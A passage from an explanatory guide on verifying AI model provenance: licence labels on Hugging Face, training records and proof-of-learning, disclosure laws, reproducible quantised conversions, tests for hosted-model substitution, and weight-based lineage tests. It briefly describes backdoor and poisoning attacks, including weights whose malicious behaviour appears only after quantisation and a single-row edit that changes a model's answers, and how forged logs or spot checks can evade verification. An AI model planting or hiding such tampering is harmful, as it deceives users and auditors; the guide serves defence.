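In their licence audit of February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues measured how often this happens. From the 1.9 million models on the site, they kept those with at least one like and added the models that these descended from. They then dropped every model with no declared training dataset anywhere in its ancestry. They searched GitHub for Python programs that load one of the remaining models, excluding projects with no stars and programs that only mention a model's name. This left 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. The chains overlap heavily,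 since they involve only 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. For these, the researchers ran a licence scanner on each project's licence, notice, copyright and README files. They counted the licence text as present if the scanner found at least 90% of it.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
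|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| With the licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| With a copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| With both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. The scan may have missed a few texts in unusual places, but far too few to explain the gap between Hugging Face and GitHub. The 15 most-followed verified organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from these organisations, seven had both the licence text and a notice.

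Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether notices were kept when datasets and models were reused. They report that models kept a compliant dataset's notice in 27.59% of cases, but this sample was small (16 of 58 dataset-to-model links). Applications kept a compliant model's notice in 5.75% of cases, a more reliable figure because it comes from 2,104 links. Both tests required the notice's exact words, so a model card that credited the dataset in other words counted as a failure.

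A missing licence text leaves users unsure what they may do with a dataset or model, and Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the text may fall outside the licence. This is a documentation fault and doesn't show that the dataset or model came from someone other than its stated publisher. For example, the popular model `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, which programs use to compare sentences, lacks the text, but that is no reason to doubt who made it.

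A dataset can also have a clear licence label that gives users no actual rights to the data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how licence labels change, gives the example of Books3, which contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under an MIT label, although the books' rights holders had granted no such permission. Adding the full MIT text would have passed a scanner's check without giving anyone the right to use the books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

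### Labels that change downstream

In the same study, Jewitt and colleagues compared the labels along 232,270 chains. They found that 62.3% of the chains passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. Without a licence, the owner keeps all rights. Yet 88.8% of the chains that included an unlicensed dataset went on to a model with a definite licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these steps from no licence to a definite one. One of them was ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, which 243 of the models used. A data team could therefore keep a short list of these datasets and check for them first.

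In another 87,639 chains, every stage had a recognised licence, but 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive licences reached the application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike licences, which require anything derived from a work to keep the same terms, reached it in only 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%). Every type of licence that imposes real obligations reached the application less than 7% of the time.

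The study calls these changes "license laundering", but labels can't show the intent that term implies. Some of the changes may be lawful. An application's label often describes only its own code, and Jewitt, Li and colleagues noted in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) that AI licences commonly allow this if the original terms accompany the model. That earlier study still counted restrictive terms as dropped in 35.5% of steps from model to application. The February audit leaves open whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. A changed label is a good reason to look for the original terms, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke them.

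The data team should ask the seller for the licence of every source in the dataset, because the finished product's licence label may not show them. `all-MiniLM-L6-v2` has an Apache-2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike licences. The register should hold the full text of each licence beside the digest of the data it covers.

### Repeat part of the training run

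In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, a way to check which data a model trained on without repeating the whole run. Training is a long series of small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to fit them better. In the simplest method,

*new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient*

The gradient depends on the old weights and the batch. It gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error.

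The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the batches used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Verifiers may have to allow a small difference because rounding varies between runs and machines (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*).

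For the firm's model, each checkpoint takes up 16 GB, so a hundred of them need 1.6 TB, and saving the optimizer state takes more. Sampling also catches large frauds much better than small ones. Suppose the log has 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier repeats 60 at random. If the trainer gave false data for 50 of the 1,000, the verifier has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of those, but the chance drops to 6% if only one is false. Missing a small fraud matters because a small amount of bad data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

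Researchers later found more serious problems. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts proof-of-learning to scientific work, reports that a dishonest trainer can construct a log that passes the check for less than honest training costs. A firm shouldn't rely on the original method against a contractor with a reason to cheat.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical check in 2023. Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* that a language model fits examples unusually well for a short time after seeing them, so a verifier can test whether the model's behaviour agrees with the declared data and their order. A trainer who uses all the declared data and secretly adds more can still pass. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method could not reliably detect such additions.

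### The dispute over forged training data

A trainer might also keep the real checkpoints and lie about the data. If two different batches change the weights in almost the same way, the trainer can replace one with the other in the log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) argued that a model's owner could do this to deny having trained on a particular record. The owner would produce a second plausible log in which the record never appears, and the verifier's recalculations would still come close to the checkpoints.

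Whether this works depends on how close the verifier requires the results to be. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues replied that repeated calculations should match exactly, and proved that existing forgery methods can't achieve that. Suliman and colleagues considered an exact match too strict when the original hardware and software are no longer available, so they measured how much honest repetitions differ. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who measures the normal variation and allows no more than that would catch those forgeries.

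*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the sceptics with a proof that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the data points that exactly reproduce a given update form a set of measure zero. A point drawn at random from a continuous range would therefore have zero probability of being one. Points that nearly reproduce the update are also rare. But a forger searches for suitable data instead of drawing it at random, and the proof doesn't cover large language models. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid exact forgery may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

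The firm can avoid much of this dispute by making the training team commit to the data in advance. If the team hands over the dataset's digest and the order of the batches before the run, it can't switch to a more convenient account of them afterwards. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes this kind of commitment in its method.

### Newer training records

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, records every update. Each entry contains hashes of the batch and the optimizer's state, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each entry is also linked to the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. To make the fingerprint, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result. A change must involve many weights to leave the fingerprint intact, so a small edit is difficult to hide. The system also repeats a random sample of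 updates in full (1% of all updates in the main tests).

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. Smaller frauds could still go undetected. If a trainer disguises undeclared data as a declared batch, and only the repeated updates can expose it, a single false update has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. With 300 false updates, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is about 5%.

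A bigger concern is that the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate, extract or alter it. That may be enough for their research leaderboard. A firm checking a contractor would do better to combine such a record with a training service or protected hardware that the contractor doesn't control.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, and they don't need a trusted program on the trainer's machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the trainer about the hidden data or model and receive proofs with the answers.

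The obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If time scaled linearly with model size, each update to the firm's 8-billion-parameter model would take about 13 minutes, and a fine-tuning run may have thousands of updates.

### Why it is harder to prove that data was left out

A trainer can prove that a model trained on a document by pointing to one step that used it, but proving that the document was never used requires accounting for every training step, showing that none is missing, and searching all the data for the document in any form.

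*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how much work it can take to check whether a text was in a model's training data. The researchers needed texts that OLMo 2, a language model whose developer released its training data, had never seen. They searched 8.3 TiB of data for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidate texts. Shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may still have remained. For most models, outsiders can't do such a search because the training data is secret.

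Asking a model to recite a text doesn't prove whether it was trained on that text either. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model may have memorised a text without repeating it. They also cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data.

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a statistical test that compares the probabilities two models assign to the words of a dataset. The models' rankings of these probabilities agree more closely if neither model has seen the dataset than if one of them trained on it. In the paper's experiments, PRISM correctly ruled out training on every dataset tried, without false positives. The tester needs access to the model's word probabilities and a second model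 that hasn't seen the data. Even a perfect result would apply only to the dataset tested. It couldn't support a claim that a model was trained on certain data "and nothing else", because nobody can list everything a trainer might have added.

For the firm's fine-tuning run, the best evidence is still a record from a training service that gave the job access only to the purchased dataset. That record doesn't cover the data the publisher used to train the base model, so the product team can tell customers that the model was "fine-tuned only on" the purchased dataset, but not "trained only on" it.

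### What the law requires developers to publish

The firm depends mostly on the publisher's disclosures to check what data the base model was trained on. The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 require some disclosure. Shen and colleagues describe the EU rules, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the Californian ones.

| | EU training-content summary | California's AB 2013 |
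|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, with a few exemptions such as national defence |
| What they publish | A summary on the European Commission's template, including the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it | A high-level summary on 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, any licences, personal information and use of synthetic data |
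| Starting date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026, for releases since 1 January 2022 |
| Who enforces it | The Commission, with fines due to begin in August 2026 | No named agency; probably the state's attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law |

AB 2013 is in force, but Elon Musk's xAI is challenging it as compelled speech and a threat to trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only a temporary suspension of the law, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to resolve. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California says the law serves an important public interest in transparency.

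Outsiders can hardly check the disclosures made under either law. Shen and colleagues conclude that the facts AB 2013 asks for, such as a range for the number of data points, are too general to test with access only to the model. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary lists public material, partners' data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would describe many large models. A summary may still be useful to the firm if it contradicts the model card.

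A regulator could learn more by inspecting the training data, but AB 2013 does not provide for audits, and Shen and colleagues doubt that public agencies have enough AI experts. They compare the problem to American food labels. In 1994, the US food regulator found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random testing, even though food, unlike training data, is easy to test in a laboratory.

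Developers also have reason to disclose little, because a full account of copyrighted data could invite lawsuits, while the penalty for breaching California's Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues put fines under the EU's transparency rules at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They see no clear way to enforce AB 2013, although Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce it.

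The firm may have to publish its own summary of training data. AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, and the law has no general exemption for open-weight models or small companies. If the firm offers its service to the public in California, its lawyers should check whether it counts as a developer. The data team could use the register to answer most of the questions about the purchased dataset, but it would have little information about the base model beyond the publisher's own summary.

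## Check that the converted or hosted model is the approved one

When a publisher signs a model, the signature usually covers the full-precision (16-bit) weights. Many people instead run a quantised copy, often one that a stranger made. The stranger can sign the copy, but the signature doesn't show whether the copy is faithful to the original.

A firm can avoid the problem by converting the signed weights itself, or by choosing a publisher that releases its own conversions. IBM, for example, uses an automated process called *gguf* to convert, test and publish its Granite models. A firm that uses a stranger's copy, or has to convince others that its own is sound, needs re-derivation, which means repeating the conversion from its stated inputs and checking that the result is identical byte for byte. This is now routine for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian,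 a Linux system, rebuild identically. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how far converted models are from that level of reproducibility.

### The 198 most popular conversions

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in the GGUF format and dropped two that contained no weights. For one file in each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find the full-precision source, any calibration file, the version of the conversion program, and a record of how and where that program was compiled. No repository had all four.

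This is largely because GGUF has no field for the program's version or its compiler settings. Publishers could put these details in model cards, but only 19 cards gave the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program used to make most GGUF files, and none gave the compiler or processor type. Otherwise the publishers did fairly well. In 148 repositories, this information was the only thing missing, though fewer would qualify if a parent model's weights were not accepted as the source of a fine-tuned one.

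A score of 0 out of 198 therefore doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files, which the study didn't test. Nor does it mean that nobody can reproduce them. Liu and Tsai tried with four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only what the model cards said, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing facts:

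- **The precision of each tensor** (an array of weights). A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests 4 bits throughout, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The finished file's header lists them, while the program's standard setting for that label gives a different list.
- **Whether the compiled program fuses multiplication with addition**, which affects rounding.

With both facts, seven of the eight files came out identical on an x86 processor, the type in most servers, and five on an Arm processor. The file that failed on both was the 4-bit version of an older conversion, made when llama.cpp was compiled to suit the processor of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six setups but didn't find the one the publisher had used. The other two Arm failures were harmless, since each came from a single tensor in which blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value.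 The trial covered only four repositories from one unusually open publisher, so it can't show how many of the 198 an outsider could reproduce.

### Why compiler settings change the bytes

llama.cpp stores each weight as a small whole number and gives each block of weights a scale, so that a weight is roughly the scale times its number. To choose the scale, the program searches for the value that reproduces the block with the least error. If two candidates are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and the choice can change the numbers stored for the whole block.

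Compilers can create such a difference by changing how often a processor rounds. The processor may multiply two numbers, round the result, then add a third and round again, or it may fuse the two operations and round only once. For example, if a machine keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A fused operation subtracts before it rounds, and leaves 0.0001.

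In Liu and Tsai's tests, the Arm build fused these operations by default and the x86 build didn't. The two machines produced different files from the same weights in three of four formats. Turning fusing off made the files match in all four. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A developer proposed turning fusing off by default in July 2026, but llama.cpp had not adopted the change by September.

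### What the conversion record must contain

The only evidence in the firm's first register that the 4 GB file came from the fine-tuned model was a conversion command containing a file name, which isn't enough information for someone to repeat the conversion.

| What to record | Entry for the 4 GB file |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Digest C, and the digest of the 16-bit GGUF file made from them on the way |
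| Recipe | The format's name and the precision of every tensor |
| Calibration file | Its digest, with the file itself kept, or "none" |
| Program | The llama.cpp release and the digest of the compiled program |
| Build | Compiler and version, fusing setting, processor type and instruction set |
| Other contents | Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata |
| Output | Digest D |

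The calibration file shows which weights matter most, and the firm has to keep it because it may be impossible to reproduce exactly. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same text with the same llama.cpp release, and none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.006%, but converting the model with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

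The training team, which checks this row of the register, can now repeat the conversion. llama.cpp writes the calibration file's folder path into the output, so a rebuild from another folder has a different digest even if every weight is the same. The team can rebuild using the same path, or compare the weights and the metadata separately. It should include the metadata because Mir2k's attack worked by changing the chat template, which is stored there.

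A match shows only that the platform team converted the model faithfully. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights whose malicious behaviour appears only after a faithful conversion. The product team should therefore run its safety tests on the 4 GB file as well.

### Spot checks and near matches

The training team might prefer to re-derive a random sample of the model. llama.cpp groups weights into blocks of 256, so the firm's model has about 31 million blocks. If someone altered 0.1% of them, each random check has a 99.9% chance of missing, and the chance that *k* checks all miss is about

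*0.999ᵏ*

For *k* = 3,000, the chance of missing every altered block is 5%, so the team has a 95% chance of sampling at least one. This holds wherever the altered blocks are, provided the team chooses its sample at random after the file can no longer change.

As with a training log, though, spot checks are poor at catching small changes, and a targeted attack needs to alter very few blocks. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the row of weights for a single word in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. In the firm's model, a row of 4,096 weights would fill 16 blocks. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of those, the team would have to check about 17% of the model, or 5.3 million blocks, and it would be simpler to convert the whole model again.

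Accepting a near match is no safer. Legitimate conversions on different machines differ slightly, and a check that tolerates those differences can also let through an attacker's small edits. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests caught randomly placed edits once they reached about 0.2% of the weights, but missed the edits to the single row, which only an exact comparison would have caught.

### Test whether a hosted model is the one it claims to be

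A customer of a hosted model has no model file to hash. The host can save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the obvious ways to detect this substitution.

| Test | What they found |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer at best, and the host can instruct it to name another |
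| Train a classifier on its writing style | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, at telling a quantised copy from the original |
| Run a benchmark | Quantised copies score almost the same, and a host can recognise the questions and use the real model for them |
| Compare exact answers | Over 100 prompts, hosts' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy |
| Compare the probabilities of each token | Sensitive even to quantisation, but many hosts don't reveal enough of them |

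An honest host can still return different answers to the same prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors, and how many requests they handle together, can change a model's responses. A rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test that allows for such honest variation and needs only the text of the answers. It works on open-weight models, because the auditor has to run a copy:

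1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. The auditor's copy of the model reads each answer and scores how surprising it is:
 *z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation*
3. The auditor adjusts the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, until the scores balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's own settings, which shift all the answers together.
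4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

The auditor sets the limit in advance by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setup the limit was 7 answers out of 200. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

On 26 hosts that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and for most of them it was below 1%. To measure detection, Mei and colleagues built dishonest cases themselves, mixing real answers from a substitute with answers from the claimed model. With 10% of answers substituted, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where it struggles:

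| Substitute for 10% of answers | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test also almost never flagged three hosts that ran Qwen in 4-bit formats, so it can't confirm that a host uses the advertised precision. It flagged a host that adds its own hidden instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though that host may well have been running the right model.

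If the firm rents extra capacity at busy times and gives the hosting company its 4 GB file, it could run this test every week, because it has its own copy. With a host like the worst of the 26, the firm would get three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing the host. The most likely wrong model is probably last month's fine-tune, left on a server by mistake. Judging by the results for previous releases, the test could easily miss it. The firm should also have the host hash the file each time it loads and send back the digest. This would catch a wrong file loaded by mistake, but a dishonest host could send a false digest.

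### Resellers of closed models

Customers of a closed model can't run its weights themselves, so they have to compare one service with another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, and between September and December 2025 they tested eight models from each of three resellers.

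The main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 model services (45.83%) matched a different model from the one they claimed to sell. In a trial with six services whose true models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, missed 18.67% of substitutions.

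The 11 failures are good evidence that something was wrong, but weaker evidence of what. Four of them matched a newer or more expensive model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has little obvious reason to make that substitution. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official results on a hard mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap can only pick from the models in its database, so the real substitute may have been a model outside it.

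A hosted model can also pass an identity test and still perform much worse than the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own service scored 83.82%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They recommend running both identity tests and a benchmark, checking who legally operates the service, and repeating some of the questions daily or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can switch models at any time. Paying more doesn't protect against this problem, since price didn't predict how far accuracy fell.

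Many customers can't run even these tests, because they see only a fixed interface and don't control the model's settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using reasoning summaries, which some services display, as evidence of which model is running.

A host can show which weights it loaded by running the model on protected hardware that signs a digest of them. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor. The number of tokens per second fell by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy host works. The customer still needs the approved digest to compare, and has to trust the hardware's maker.

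### A draft standard for signed answers

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that hosts sign every answer. The signature would cover digests of the prompt, the answer and the model's weights, along with the time and a number used only once. The customer would fetch the host's public key from its website and check the signature. Other signed records would link the key to a particular deployment, the deployment to the weights, and the weights to the training data.

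The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual, and no part of the IETF has adopted it. Version 00 is dated 31 March 2026, version 01 followed on 26 August, and version 00 expired on 2 October. A firm shouldn't write it into a contract as a standard.

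The biggest weakness is that the host fills in the digest of the weights. A dishonest host could run a cheap model and sign its answers with the expensive model's digest, and the signatures would be valid. Protected hardware could prevent this if it let only the approved software use the key. Version 00 has a field for hardware evidence, but its steps for verifying an answer don't include checking that evidence. The customer also has to rebuild the signed message from the answer and its headers, but the headers Sharif lists omit two items in that message, the model version and the deployment's identifier.

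For quantised models, the draft's conversion record lists the digests of the source, the output and the conversion program, and the size of the error in each layer. It leaves out the calibration file and the compiler settings, so an outsider couldn't reliably repeat the conversion. Sharif suggests rejecting models with unusually large errors, but that check could miss small edits like those Liu and Tsai made to a single row.

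Two other individual drafts deal with parts of the problem. One, submitted to the IETF in August 2026, would have providers publish a list of the services allowed to run their models and state whether they sign every answer, so that customers would notice a missing signature. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) ties each signed receipt to evidence from protected hardware and requires somebody to check that evidence before relying on the receipt. It doesn't cover attestation of the graphics processor.

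## Test a model's declared ancestry from its weights and outputs

The training team fine-tuned the firm's 8-billion-parameter model before the platform team had a service to record the run. If nobody kept the training machine's copy of the download either, the firm has to look for evidence of the model's base in the weights. A buyer has to do the same if somebody disputes the base model a publisher names, or if the publisher doesn't name one, as is the case for most publishers on Hugging Face.

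Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than two separately trained models are to each other. Lineage tests rely on this difference. They are only a fallback for a missing training record, because a similarity score often can't distinguish the true parent from its close relatives.

### What independent training looks like

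The choice of test depends on what the tester can see.

| Access | What the tester compares | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights | The weights, layer by layer | The files, but no need to run the models |
| Both models, running on the tester's machine | Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads | Usually a graphics processor, and a set of texts |
| An interface to the suspect model | Its answers, or the probabilities it gives to words | Many requests, and other models for comparison |

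Each test starts from the null hypothesis that two developers trained their models independently, from different random weights. To reject it, the tester has to know how similar independently trained models normally are and show that the suspect pair is well outside that range.

The models used to establish that range should resemble the suspect pair in everything except ancestry. Cisco points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, so a matching architecture shows only that two teams chose the same design. Anyone can reuse a tokenizer too. The StableLM and Pythia model families were trained independently, but both use the tokenizer made for GPT-NeoX. An interface may report how many tokens a prompt contains, which gives a clue to the tokenizer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tests such counts only as a sign of a model's family and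 says they do not prove ancestry.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 7B with seven public models that have the same number of layers, width and layer type, but were trained from scratch by other organisations. On a scale where 1 means identical, all seven scored within 0.0005 of zero. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995.

### Solar Open and Composer 2

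In January 2026 a critic alleged that Solar Open, which the Korean company Upstage said it had trained from scratch, came from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. The critic cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights, small sets of numbers that rescale the signals inside each layer. For two lists of numbers *x* and *y*,

*cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)*

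The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Most of a model's weights scatter around zero, so two independent models have a cosine close to 0, and 96.8% would be overwhelming evidence of a link. But normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, and any two lists of positive numbers all fairly close to 1 point in much the same direction.

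Suppose two unrelated models have normalisation weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The product of two matching entries averages 1 × 1 = 1, and the square of an entry averages 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, so

*cosine similarity ≈ 1 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.96*

Correlation subtracts each list's mean first, so it measures only whether the entries rise and fall together. For these two lists it would be near zero, usually within 0.03 of it if each has 4,096 entries. With a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.2, the cosine between unrelated models would be about 0.968, the same as the critic's figure.

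Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, people argued for days about a reported correlation until someone showed it beside the usual range for unrelated models. A re-analysis found that the measure was not enough to show a link between the models. The critic who reported the correlation could have discovered this by running the same comparison on a few models that nobody suspected.

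A weak accusation doesn't prove that the accused model is independent. Upstage answered with its training logs and checkpoints, which are better evidence of independence. A company could invent a log, but a convincing series of checkpoints is harder to fake. The earliest should be nearly random, later ones should improve gradually, and outsiders can compare each with the alleged parent.

A dispute in March 2026 over an undisclosed base model ended without any statistical analysis. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had released Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A model identifier revealed the base, and Cursor confirmed it. Outsiders couldn't have compared the weights because Cursor hadn't published Composer 2's. The identifier alone would have been weak evidence, since engineers sometimes leave an old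 name on a new model, but it gave people a specific question to ask the company.

### Compare the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares models without downloading them in full. It takes around two minutes to read 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of downloading about 15 GB. It uses each layer's role, position and size to choose which weights to read, so it samples two models of the same shape in exactly the same places. It then compares the samples in four ways, including their cosine similarity and how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer.

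The tool can also read 4-bit files like the firm's. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. So the test could show that the firm's 4 GB file came from the publisher's model, but it might not show whether anyone had fine-tuned the model before it was rounded.

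Thakur and Khoury compare weights in pairs. In many networks, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. One matrix, *W_in*, carries the signal into this calculation and another, *W_out*, carries the result back. The test multiplies them:

*M = W_out × W_in*

Training gives *M* a component along the identity matrix *I* (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and it does so in unrelated models too. The test therefore removes that component:

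*R = M − (sum of M's diagonal ÷ d) × I*

Here *d* is the number of rows in *M*. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' *R* matrices, averaged over all blocks. Removing the shared component corrects much the same error as subtracting the mean from the normalisation weights. In tests on small language models, this removal cut the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

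Those tests covered 21 related pairs and 24 unrelated ones. The related models had been fine-tuned, quantised, or pruned (stripped of up to 70% of their weights), and all scored at least 0.855. No unrelated pair scored above 0.004. Heavier training lowers the score. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored only 0.336 against its parent, still far above the scores of the seven independent models.

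Even a gap that large has limited formal strength when there are few models to compare. If the suspect scores higher than all *n* independent models, the most the method can guarantee is a p-value (the probability of such a result if the suspect were independent too) of at most

*1 ÷ (n + 1)*

With seven models, that is 12.5%. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and few designs have been reused that often. The method also can't compare models that differ in depth or width.

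A merged model has more than one parent, and modelDNA can estimate how much came from each. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool searches for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the maker's published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The user has to list the possible parents, and if a true parent is missing, the tool may attribute part of the model to a grandparent.

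In the firm's case, the main difficulty is telling close relatives apart. The most likely mistake is that the training team started from an older version of the publisher's model, and a tool may match the fine-tune to both that version and the declared one. For example, modelDNA reports a tie when it finds that a fine-tune resembles Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3 equally.

The firm can do better because it has all the files. Any layers that fine-tuning left unchanged should match the download's byte for byte. If they do, and they differ from the older version's, the firm has very strong evidence of which version the team used. If every layer changed, the platform team can subtract each candidate's weights from the fine-tuned model's and see which difference is smaller. This evidence is weaker, but it should be enough to choose between two versions if one difference is much smaller than the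 other.

### Compare activations and outputs

Two models with different weights can behave alike, so tests of behaviour need more care. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, SVCCA, an established method for comparing activations, ranked related pairs of models above unrelated pairs 99% to 100% of the time. CKA, another established method, did so only 83% to 86% of the time.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *TokenPrint* how behaviour can mislead. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and used activations near the final layer to list each model's 20 most likely next words or word fragments. The score for two models is the number of entries their lists share, divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists.

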